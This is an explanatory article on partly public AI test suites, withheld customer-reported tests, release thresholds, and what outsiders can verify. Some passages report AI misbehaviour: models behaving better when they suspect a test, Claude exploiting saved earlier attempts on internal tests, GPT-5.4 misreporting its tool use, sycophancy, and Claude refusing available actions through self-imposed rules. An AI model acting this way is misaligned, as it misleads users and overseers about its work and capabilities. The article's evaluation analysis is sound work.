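# Partly public AI test suites: withheld customer-reported tests, release thresholds and what outsiders can verify

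## What a partly public test suite is, and why some tests are withheld

Before an AI developer releases a new model, it runs the model through a test suite, which is a collection of prepared inputs, each with a rule for judging the response. Some developers publish their suites and others keep them private. In a partly public suite, anyone can read and run some of the tests (the public part), while the developer or another keeper withholds the rest (the withheld part, or private extension). Many of the withheld tests may be based on failures that customers reported to the developer. When the developer announces that a model passed the whole suite, outsiders can repeat only the public tests. The verifiability gap is the difference between what the developer claims about the whole suite and what outsiders can check.

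No AI developer appears to have published a policy that combines customer-reported tests, a withheld part and one standard for both the public and withheld parts. The example below is therefore invented, and each real case shows part of this arrangement.

### The parts of a test

Suppose a shop uses an AI support assistant built on a developer's model. The shop accepts returns of opened appliances for 14 days. A customer asks about returning a kettle she bought three weeks ago, and the assistant tells her she has 30 days. She posts it back, the shop refuses a refund, and the shop complains to the developer. An engineer at the developer turns the complaint into a test item. The item consists of an input (the customer's question and the shop's policy page), the expected behaviour (the assistant gives the 14-day limit and promises no refund), and a rule for scoring the response.

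A grader applies the rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts graders into code, models and people. Code could search the reply for "14 days" and check that the shop's database holds no new refund. This check is inexpensive and repeatable, but it would fail an assistant that correctly wrote "two weeks". A second model is better at handling different wordings, but its verdicts vary from run to run and someone has to compare them with human judgement. People are the best graders, but they are slow and expensive.

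The harness is the software around the model during the test. It supplies the policy page, the tools and the memory, and sets the number of retries and the limits on time or length. Changing any of these can change the result, so a score measures the model and the harness together.

The pass threshold is the score a model must reach on the suite before release. Whether one threshold can cover both the public and withheld tests depends on how the developer combines the two. The threshold is usually high for failures the developer has already fixed. Anthropic, for example, recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% on tests that check whether a system still handles what it used to handle. People make the release decision and may weigh the score against other factors.

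### Public tests and public scores

A developer can publish a score without publishing the test behind it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the model's result on DeceptionBench, a public benchmark that anyone can run. The same table gives a rate of 49.2% on "Internal Sycophancy", Meta's own test of how far the model tells users what they want to hear, which outsiders cannot reproduce. On some subjects, a developer does not publish even a score. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the previous version of the model, gives no quantitative results in its content-safety summary. Meta states there that it developed internal risk thresholds and made sure that its assistant, Meta AI, met its standards before release.

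Selective publication of this kind seems to be common. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper on a daily test of language models, describes evaluation as largely private, with providers often choosing which of their own results to publish.

Some benchmarks already come in two parts. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) describes designs in which developers measure their progress on a public test set and then ask the benchmark's keeper to run their model on a private one. Cruz and Aji object that developers can still over-optimise for a kind of task that they know is coming. In a suite built from customers' complaints, a good score on the public part is also weaker evidence about the rest. Benchmark designers can write both sets to the same plan, whereas the kettle item is withheld because of where it came from.

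### Why a developer withholds a test

The most obvious reason is confidentiality. The kettle complaint includes the customer's name and order number, and other complaints will contain a business's prices, its suppliers or the instructions it wrote for its assistant, which it may regard as trade secrets. Engineers can remove the names or write an artificial conversation around the same mistake, but they may lose the detail that caused the failure. Showing the records only to one trusted outsider does not always help. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that data-protection law such as the EU's GDPR may obstruct a private transfer of user data as well as its release. They are writing about training data, but tests made from production data (records of real use of a deployed system) seem to raise the same problem.

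Publishing a test can also show people how to exploit the fault it checks for. Anyone who reads the kettle item learns which question makes the assistant falsely promise a refund, and can try it on every shop that uses the same model until the developer fixes the fault. Similarly, Meta leaves details of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse out of both Muse Spark reports because, it says, disclosure would weaken them. Bucknall and colleagues add that in fields such as cybersecurity, the test items themselves may contain harmful information.

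The remaining reason for withholding tests is to keep their scores valid. Developers train models on text from much of the web, which can include published test items. A model trained on those items can reproduce the answers, so its score rises even though its ability has not. Researchers call this contamination. One way to estimate it is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare scores. Cruz and Aji cite a 2024 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems to mirror GSM8k, a widely used public set. Accuracy on the new problems fell by up to 13% for models in the Phi and Mistral families.

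Deliberate tuning does similar damage. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars' software tracked the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform whenever these readings did not match the official test. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

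That comparison supports hiding tests from the developer, but a developer that withholds its own tests can still see them. Keeping the kettle item off the web guards against accidental contamination, but the developer's engineers can still train on it. They have good reason to, because the item exists so that somebody will repair the fault. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stricter arrangement in which hardware would hide the test from the developer and the model from the tester, partly to stop the developer from training the model to behave safely only on the tested tasks.

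*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) disputes that secrecy is the right remedy for contamination. It argues that developers can more easily filter test items out of their training data when they know what the items are, and that outsiders need the items and the responses to investigate a suspicious score. The proposal still allows held-out sets, access restricted to verified people, and release after a fixed embargo.

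### Tests that a model identifies as tests

Publishing a test can also spoil it if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Meta looked for signs of this in Muse Spark by having a language model read the reasoning text that Muse Spark produced during Meta's alignment evaluations (tests of honesty, obedience to instructions and similar conduct). The language model marked every sample in which the text showed even a vague suspicion of a test. The summary of Meta's report gives a rate of 19.8% of samples on publicly available benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones. The detailed chapter gives 17.6% and 1.0% for what looks like the same comparison.

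The gap is wide under both ways of averaging, but its size depends a good deal on which is used. The 17.6% is the unweighted mean of six public benchmarks. Two versions of DeceptionBench, at about 36% each, account for most of it, and the other four benchmarks range from roughly 7% to 12%. Pooling the samples in Meta's table, which gives large benchmarks more weight, produces rates of about 10% and 1%.

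Meta offers two explanations. The model's training data may have included public discussion of the benchmarks, or the internal scenarios may have looked more realistic. Withholding tests would address the first problem, but unrealistic scenarios would have to be rewritten, because a prompt that orders a model to lie looks like a test whether or not anyone has published it. Meta's comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because the public and internal tests also differ in subject.

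On three of the public benchmarks, Muse Spark behaved better in samples where it showed suspicion of being tested. On AbstentionBench, where the right response is often to decline to answer for lack of information, it correctly abstained in 82% of the samples that showed suspicion and in 57% of the others. Meta counts three of 20 evaluations as affected and treats the analysis as preliminary. Some feature of a question could prompt both the suspicion and the better answer, and a model might also act on a suspicion that doesn't appear in its reasoning text. The results give some support for withholding tests, but they do not show that publishing the tests caused the suspicion.

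### Which reasons expire

Once a failure is fixed and every customer has moved to the repaired version, outsiders can no longer exploit it, though any hazardous information in the test item remains hazardous. The test's validity matters for as long as the developer keeps using it. Cruz and Aji therefore want secrecy to be temporary. They propose an examination for language models in which organisers seal the problems, entrants commit their models before any task is revealed, and the organisers publish the problems and scoring code after the results.

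A customer's confidentiality may have no end date. The shop might consent to publication next year or never, whether or not the model has been repaired. A policy on withheld tests therefore needs a disclosure threshold, which is the condition on which the developer publishes a withheld item or result or shows it to an outsider. The condition may be a fix, a date or consent, but it has to fit the reason for withholding. The kettle item has to meet more than one condition, because after the repair it no longer helps anyone to cheat the shop but still contains the customer's order.

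### Seven claims in one sentence

A developer that announces "the model passed our private tests" is making at least seven claims. When tests are public, an outsider can examine several of these claims by reading the test items and rerunning them, but when tests are withheld, each claim needs separate evidence.

1. The items exist. A reader who sees only a verdict cannot tell a suite of 5,000 tests from a suite of 50.

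2. The developer fixed the items beforehand. Someone who chooses the tests after seeing the answers can choose a pass. Cruz and Aji suggest that organisers publish a hash of the sealed tests, a short code that later shows whether anyone has altered them.

3. The items are sound. Anthropic asks that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a response. Faulty items can hide large differences: on the original GSM8k, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made equally many errors, but on a corrected version that Cruz and Aji cite, Llama made eight times as many as Claude. A total score will not reveal such faults. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports items in MMLU, a popular examination-style benchmark, on which some models that did well elsewhere did worse, and it took the results on each item to find them.

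4. The items are representative of the failures that customers meet. Anthropic advises developers to take tests from their bug tracker and support queue, so that the suite reflects actual use. But a customer who believes a wrong refund rule, and never finds out, files no complaint.

5. The developer ran this model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could swap versions between the test and the release, and they suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. Even without any deceit the word "model" is loose. Meta measured a sycophancy rate of 62.9% for Muse Spark alone and 50.1% for Meta AI, the product built on it, in its Thinking mode.

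6. The score is correct. This covers the grader, the harness and the counting rule. In an example from Anthropic, a system succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task. The chance that it succeeds three times out of three is about 42%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once in three is about 98%, so a score means little until the developer states which of these it counted.

7. The developer dropped no failing item. There are honest grounds for deleting tests: when a strong model fails an item on every one of many attempts, Anthropic finds, the item is most often broken. That leaves outsiders unable to tell a repair to the suite from the removal of an embarrassing result. Selection can also happen one level up, among whole models. Cruz and Aji cite evidence that providers tried as many as 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and disclosed only the one that scored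 best.

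## From a customer's complaint to a release test: how one threshold covers both parts

Turning the kettle complaint into a release decision takes several steps, and the developer's choice at each step affects what the final score means.

### Report and consent

The shop first has to send the developer the conversation, because an engineer needs the exact question, the policy page as the assistant received it, and the shop's instructions to the assistant. NVIDIA's *Design a customer evaluation*, a guide to building tests around a customer's use of a model, recommends asking for the raw inputs exactly as the customer's system sends them. The developer also needs consent. Permission to investigate a fault doesn't obviously cover keeping the conversation as a test for years, training on it or publishing it, so a careful developer would ask about each separately.

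A developer's engineers may be unable to read a conversation until someone reports it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. Its privacy and security controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, particularly unreported ones. Anthropic says that these controls protect users but kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. It asked users to keep reporting problems through the /bug command in Claude Code, its programming tool, or the thumbs-down button in its apps.

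Anthropic made a similar request in November 2026, after complaints that Claude was leaving tasks unfinished. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), company representative Edwin Arbus asked affected users for their session IDs so that Anthropic could trace the causes.

A suite that depends on user reports reflects which problems users report and how they describe them. Anthropic notes in its guide to evaluating agents that user feedback is sparse and skewed towards severe problems, and users rarely explain why something failed.

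### Removing the customer's details

Much of the redaction can be automated. *When Marketing Reads Your Eval Cases*, a post on the engineer's blog tianpan.co, recommends searching for known formats of customer identifiers, running software that recognises names and account numbers, and keeping a list of forbidden internal terms. The engineer handling the kettle item would replace the customer's name and order number with invented ones in the same format.

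That may be enough for a test that stays inside the company, but it may not be enough for a published one, because anyone could paste a sentence of the returns policy into a search engine and find the shop.

### Reproducing the failure

The engineer now runs the redacted item repeatedly on the same model and harness to see whether the failure returns. If the assistant gets the kettle question wrong one time in four, a single rerun will probably produce the right answer, and the engineer may dismiss the complaint as a fluke. Twenty runs would produce about five failures. The engineer also runs the original conversation to check whether the redaction removed the cause.

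The 2025 faults were hard to reproduce because they affected only some requests. In one, Anthropic's routing system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Everyone else saw normal performance, so users' reports conflicted.

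Another fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a chip. The fault sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. A complaint can therefore lead to a repair without producing a usable test.

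Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. Running them in production matters because a kettle item that runs only on a correctly configured test server would miss a routing fault.

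Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) covers a second series of complaints, which the company traced to three changes in the product around the model. Again, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. One change was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude remembered less and less of why it had chosen its course. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the bug. A test item with one question and one answer could not catch it, because the bug appears only after an hour's pause.

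Another change was an instruction to keep Claude's text short, including a limit of 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples allowed it to find and fix the problems.

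In both incidents, users noticed faults that the existing tests had missed, which supports building release tests from complaints. Fortune (2026) quotes one user who appreciated the April explanation but did not trust that Anthropic had resolved every issue. Anthropic did not name the evaluation that showed the 3% drop, so outsiders could not rerun it to check the repair.

### Deciding what the right answer is

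The shop's records may not show what the assistant should have said. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes this problem in a system that looks for passwords and keys left in code. A programmer may close an alert because it was wrong, or because they have replaced the key, accepted the risk or need to get on with their work. Similarly, the shop might later refund the kettle out of goodwill. An engineer who took the refund as proof that the assistant was right would write a test with the wrong answer. NVIDIA advises developers who write their own labels to have the customer check and approve them.

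Some complaints have no obvious right answer. Arbus suggested that Claude may leave tasks unfinished because it is too cautious, following self-imposed rules so strictly that it refuses actions available to it. A test that rewarded only finishing the task could produce a model that ignores sensible limits. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. The kettle item therefore needs a second item in which the customer writes after ten days and the assistant should accept the return, because an assistant that refuses every return would otherwise pass.

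The grader should suit the expected behaviour. For the kettle item, code can check the refund and a second model can check the wording. Anthropic also suggests keeping a reference solution, which is a response known to be correct, and confirming that it passes every grader. Grading errors can be large enough to determine whether a model is released. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark. One grader had rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults it had found and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

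A simple check is enough for some failures. The third fault of 2025 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. Anthropic afterwards added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. OpenAI has also turned incidents into tests.

### Freezing the item and assigning it to a part

Before anyone runs the new model, the developer should freeze the item, its grader, the harness and the number of attempts under one version number. GitHub recorded the prompt, model, dataset version and system configuration for every run so it could compare each result with a known baseline. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a course on running tests automatically as software changes, includes a script that copies the tests before any run and grades from that copy. The script also deletes the tests from the files Claude works on. This precaution is warranted because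 Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the saved history of earlier attempts.

Engineers will still find broken items after the freeze and have to repair or remove them. A developer could make those changes visible by publishing a log that gives the item number, date and reason for each one, without revealing what the withheld tests contain. Anthropic similarly gave a brief reason each time it redacted or removed a cluster from the data on Claude's use that it shared with outside partners.

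Last, the developer assigns the item to the public or the withheld part. It withholds the kettle item because the fault is still open and the shop has not agreed to publication. The developer should make this decision before it sees the new model's results. Otherwise, it can publish the items the model passes and withhold the ones the model fails.

### What a rewritten item loses

The developer could instead publish a rewritten version of the kettle item. Suppose the customer wrote, "hi got a kettle off you 3 wks ago, used it once and the lid sticks. my sister took hers back after a month no problem?? can i send it back". Suppose also the shop's policy page gives a 30-day limit for unopened goods at the top and the 14-day limit for opened appliances in a note under the delivery charges. A tidy public version might read, "A shop accepts opened appliances for 14 days. A customer opened a kettle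 she bought 21 days ago. Can she return it?"

The rewrite protects the shop, but it also removes the 30-day limit that misled the assistant, the sister's story that seemed to confirm it, and the awkward page layout. The public version only requires comparing two numbers, so a model could pass it every time and still give the shop's customers the wrong answer.

GitHub ran into this problem when its system had to judge one flagged value in a piece of code. If a nearby value had a more suspicious name, the model could give a plausible explanation of that value instead. Examples with only one candidate value would have hidden the mistake. NVIDIA goes further and tells engineers not to clean up a customer's data or generate any synthetic examples. The tianpan.co post also claims that synthetic inputs miss failures that real ones catch, but it gives no measurements.

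GitHub's position seems more useful for a public suite. GitHub uses synthetic examples to supplement realistic data and builds them around failures it has seen, including the distractions. A good rewrite of the kettle item would invent a different shop and product but keep the two conflicting limits and the misleading anecdote. The developer can then run both versions on the old model. If the model fails the original in 25% of attempts and the rewrite in 2%, the rewrite no longer reproduces most of the failures.

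### Pooled and separate thresholds

Suppose the developer has 300 public items and 40 withheld ones, all made from complaints, and promises that "the same 95% threshold" covers both. These numbers are invented.

| Items counted | Passed | Score | 95% interval | Meets 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public part | 294 of 300 | 98.0% | 95.7–99.1% | Yes |
| Withheld part | 32 of 40 | 80.0% | 65.2–89.5% | No |
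| Both parts pooled | 326 of 340 | 95.9% | 93.2–97.5% | Yes |
| Withheld part after seven deletions | 32 of 33 | 97.0% | 84.7–99.5% | Yes |

If the developer pools the items, the model passes and goes on sale. With separate thresholds, the model would have to pass 38 of the 40 withheld items, and it would not be released because it falls short. The wording of the promise allows either rule.

Pooling gives the withheld part a weight of less than 12%. The pooled threshold requires 323 passes, so a model that passes 294 public tests needs to pass only 29 of the 40 withheld ones. If the public part grew to 1,000 tests and the model still passed 98% of them, it would need to pass only eight withheld tests. A developer can therefore weaken the standard for customers' complaints by publishing more tests that its model already passes.

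GitHub's secret-scanning work used a separate threshold for recall, the share of real keys and passwords that the system catches. The main aim was to reduce false alarms, but a change could advance only if any fall in recall stayed within a limit set beforehand, no matter how many false alarms it removed. GitHub reports 95% fewer false alarms on its test data with recall inside the limit, but it does not say what the limit was, so readers cannot check how strict it was.

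A developer can also easily defeat separate thresholds by deleting items the model fails. In the last row of the table, the developer removes seven of the eight withheld items that the model failed, and the score rises from 80% to 97% with no change to the model. Outsiders who knew only the percentage would see a success. If they also knew the number of items, they would see it drop from 40 to 33 and could ask why. An auditor who samples the withheld items would need to sample from the deleted ones too.

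### How much a score on 40 items can show

The table's intervals give the range of true pass rates that are reasonably compatible with each score. They use Wilson's method, which remains usable for small samples and for scores near 100%. For a score p on n items, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A score of 95% on 300 items is compatible with a true pass rate of 91.9% to 96.9%, but on 40 items the range is 83.5% to 98.6%. With only 40 items, a model that would fail one in six similar complaints could reach the threshold by luck, and a model whose true pass rate is above the threshold could miss it.

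Forty items are too few for the developer to require that the lower end of the interval reach 95%, because even a perfect score has a lower end of 91.2%. Meeting that requirement would take at least 73 items and a pass on every one. Small declines are also hard to detect, because a drop of 3%, like the one Anthropic found in April 2026, amounts to about one item in 40.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent and a random sample of the failures that matter, which complaints are not. If ten items in a customer's test set share one failure pattern, NVIDIA asks whether the system fails that way in production or someone over-sampled a known issue. Ten versions of the kettle complaint would make up a quarter of the withheld score while testing little more than one fault. The interval therefore understates the true uncertainty.

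### Why an equal number is not an equal standard

Even with separate thresholds and plenty of items, a score of 95% would mean different things in the two parts. Each of the 40 withheld items is in the suite because a model failed it, so the model that customers complained about started with a score of zero on them. The public part may consist mostly of ordinary questions that models have long answered correctly. A developer might therefore need a great deal of repair work to reach 80% on the complaints and none to reach 98% on the public part.

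Some of the apparent repair may be luck. If the old model fails each of the 40 questions one time in four, rerunning it unchanged would produce about 30 passes, or 75%. The new model's 32 passes would then be barely an improvement. To distinguish repair from luck, the developer has to run both models on every item the same number of times and report both scores.

Training can distort the withheld score in the opposite direction. A developer that trains on the kettle conversation may produce a model that answers correctly about kettles but not about toasters. Engineers can check for this by writing several variants of each complaint and keeping some out of training.

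A percentage also gives every item the same weight. A wrong return date loses the shop some money and goodwill, while revealing one customer's address to another could put someone in danger. Developers can also underestimate how much a problem will bother users, even when their tests detect it. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code after its tests showed that this made the tool slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change in April, calling it the wrong tradeoff.

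The threshold should probably depend on how serious a failure is and whether the developer has fixed it, rather than on whether the item is public. Anthropic advises expecting a score of nearly 100% on things a system used to handle, which makes sense for repaired faults in both the public and withheld parts. A lower score may be acceptable for a fault that engineers are still working on, if the old model did worse.

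### A rule of no failures on severe items

For the most serious complaints, the developer could refuse to release a model that fails even one item. Passing any number of easy public items would not offset that failure. A 95% threshold would allow two failures in 40, and both could be leaked addresses. After release, a fault that appears in just 1% of relevant conversations will appear about 100 times in 10,000 of them.

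Under this rule, good models will sometimes fail by chance. Suppose a model handles each of 40 severe items correctly 99% of the time. Its chance of passing all 40 in one run is about 67%, and if it has to pass each item three times, the chance falls to 30%. A developer under pressure could keep rerunning the suite, and at 67% per run, the model has a 96% chance of passing at least once in three runs. The rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance. It also has to allow for broken items, because one faulty grader could block a release and leave customers with an older model that fails more often.

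If any severe item can stop a release, staff have a reason to record new complaints as minor. A perfect score on a small set is also weak evidence, since ten passes out of ten are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 72%.

No AI developer appears to publish a zero-failure rule for tests based on severe problems reported by customers. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, describes in its public handbook how it evaluates AI models for its products. The handbook lists correctness scores and, for urgent cases, a five-day process that ends in a go/no-go decision, but it gives no pass mark.

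The closest thing to public release rules may be large developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Although a mistaken refund is far less dangerous than the risks these frameworks cover, a zero-failure rule for complaints would have the same problem, because the developer would decide which complaints were severe.

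## OpenAI's tests built from users' conversations

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, makes some of its safety tests from conversations in which its earlier models responded badly. It publishes the scores but keeps the conversations private, so outsiders can see roughly as much of these tests as of the withheld part in the kettle example.

### Scores on a deliberately hard set

OpenAI introduced these tests, the Production Benchmarks, in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), the safety report for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI already had a standard set of requests for content that its policies forbid, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. Recent models passed almost all of it, so the set no longer showed whether a new model was safer than the last. The new set consists of conversations that resemble production data, in several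 languages and usually with many turns. A grading model checks each response against the relevant policy, and the score is the share of responses that it does not mark as unsafe.

| Category | Standard set: ChatGPT agent | Production Benchmarks: ChatGPT agent | Production Benchmarks: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 100% | 85.4% | 77.9% |
| Non-violent crime | 100% | 82.6% | 73.9% |
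| Violent crime | 100% | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 100% (all self-harm) | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Threatening hate | 100% (all hate) | 89.1% | 74.6% |
| Threatening harassment | No separate score | 80.3% | 67.2% |

ChatGPT agent and the older model o3 performed equally well on the standard set, but ChatGPT agent was ahead in all 11 categories on the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI warns that it designed the Production Benchmarks to be difficult and expected lower scores, so the 80.3% for threatening conversations doesn't measure how often ChatGPT agent handles them correctly in ordinary use.

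In later cards, OpenAI says it built the set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It does not say which models those were, so some of o3's deficit may be because the set contains o3's own failures.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used the same tests. The faster of the two main GPT-5 models did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on threatening hate and on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the exploitative responses and judged the violations to be low in severity. For threatening hate, they noted that OpenAI's o4-mini model had a similar score. OpenAI released GPT-5 and promised improvements. A rule against any significant decline would have blocked the release, so OpenAI applied some other standard, which it did not publish.

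The GPT-5 card also compares a test with real use. On a fixed set of production-like conversations, the same GPT-5 model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o for sycophancy. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score on conversations of this kind as a reward in training, so the model might only have learned to do well on the test. But sycophancy also fell in early trials with users, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, suggesting that most of the improvement was genuine.

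### What OpenAI published in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives Production Benchmark scores for seven models. The three GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, scored about as well as earlier ones except on gore, where the score fell from 80.0% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for Sol, 60.0% for Terra and 58.5% for Luna. OpenAI acknowledges the lower gore scores and points to extra protections for users it believes are under 18. It says it runs these tests to ensure that each model's underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar", but it doesn't give the bar as a number, so readers cannot tell whether 58.5% was above it or whether OpenAI made an exception.

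OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still reports the Production Benchmarks. The score is now called the safe completion rate and covers a model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI has added production-based tests for users under 18 and for models that act through other software. It reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all of its safety evaluations.

OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that only scores in the same table are directly comparable, so a score in this card can't be reliably compared with one from 2025. In the GPT-5.6 card, for example, OpenAI merged hate and harassment into one category. Each card therefore shows how a new model compares with a few recent ones, but outsiders can't combine the cards to track progress over a long period.

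### Predicting failures by replaying conversations

Developers cannot use a test set of hard cases to estimate how often a failure will occur after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for estimating that rate. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then fix a grading prompt for each kind they want to track, and the share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

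The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to false claims of having finished a task. They removed identifying details automatically and used only conversations from people whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and traffic through the API, the service that businesses use to build their own products on OpenAI's models. A shop assistant like the one in the kettle example would normally run through the API, so its conversations would not have been in the sample.

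Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the Production Benchmarks, which they call Challenging Prompts. Among the forbidden-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the Production Benchmarks in seven. Three of the benchmarks' six misses were on extremism, where they had recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a change. Thirteen cases are few, but the result matters because OpenAI uses the Production Benchmarks in launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Tests built from known failures can show whether a model still makes them but may not predict well whether users will encounter more of them.

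The forecasts were less reliable about size than about direction. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been forecast as 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further off, as these rates per 100,000 replies show.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
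| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its use of tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its largest error was in predicting the rate of calculator hacking, in which a model does a sum with its web browser and behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the real rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

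Across all 20 categories, the simulation was slightly less accurate on average than a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates, although it was more accurate in 11 of them. It did better where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate than the forecast in eight of 11 such categories. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but they cannot know beforehand which categories will have them.

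The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. These did not significantly beat either the previous rates or the Production Benchmarks. After the release, the researchers improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The new forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome, but too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two errors in its comparison figures, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. Williams and colleagues disclose all this and say that the final advantage over the Production Benchmarks should not count as confirmed.

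Much of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. The researchers isolated this error by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, since a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. They estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Accurate simulation is harder when a model uses tools. To replay the kettle conversation properly, OpenAI would need the shop's order database as it stood that day, and it could not let an untested model issue real refunds.

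The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses and tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. They gave the imitator the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to other services. A judging model then tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitator didn't have that help.

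OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, but that fault was fairly common and the researchers ran the audit after the release. A fault that leaks a customer's address once in a million conversations would probably need a test written for it.

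### Private tests that models still recognise

Meta's results did not show whether models flag public tests as possible evaluations because the tests are public or because they are unrealistic. Williams and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations and task records came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional evaluations, including two that OpenAI keeps private. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

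The experiment measured whether a model could recognise a test when asked, not whether it would suspect one unprompted. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested, and again found similar rates in real and simulated conversations. Later models may suspect tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of a card from November 2026, quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

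### Forecasts that outsiders can read

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts before it knows the outcome. In the GPT-5.6 card, it predicts that about 8.6 in 100,000 of Sol's replies will break its harassment policy. It also predicts a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and says Sol still meets its safety bar. Such forecasts are more useful to an outsider than a statement that the model passed, because they can turn out to be wrong.

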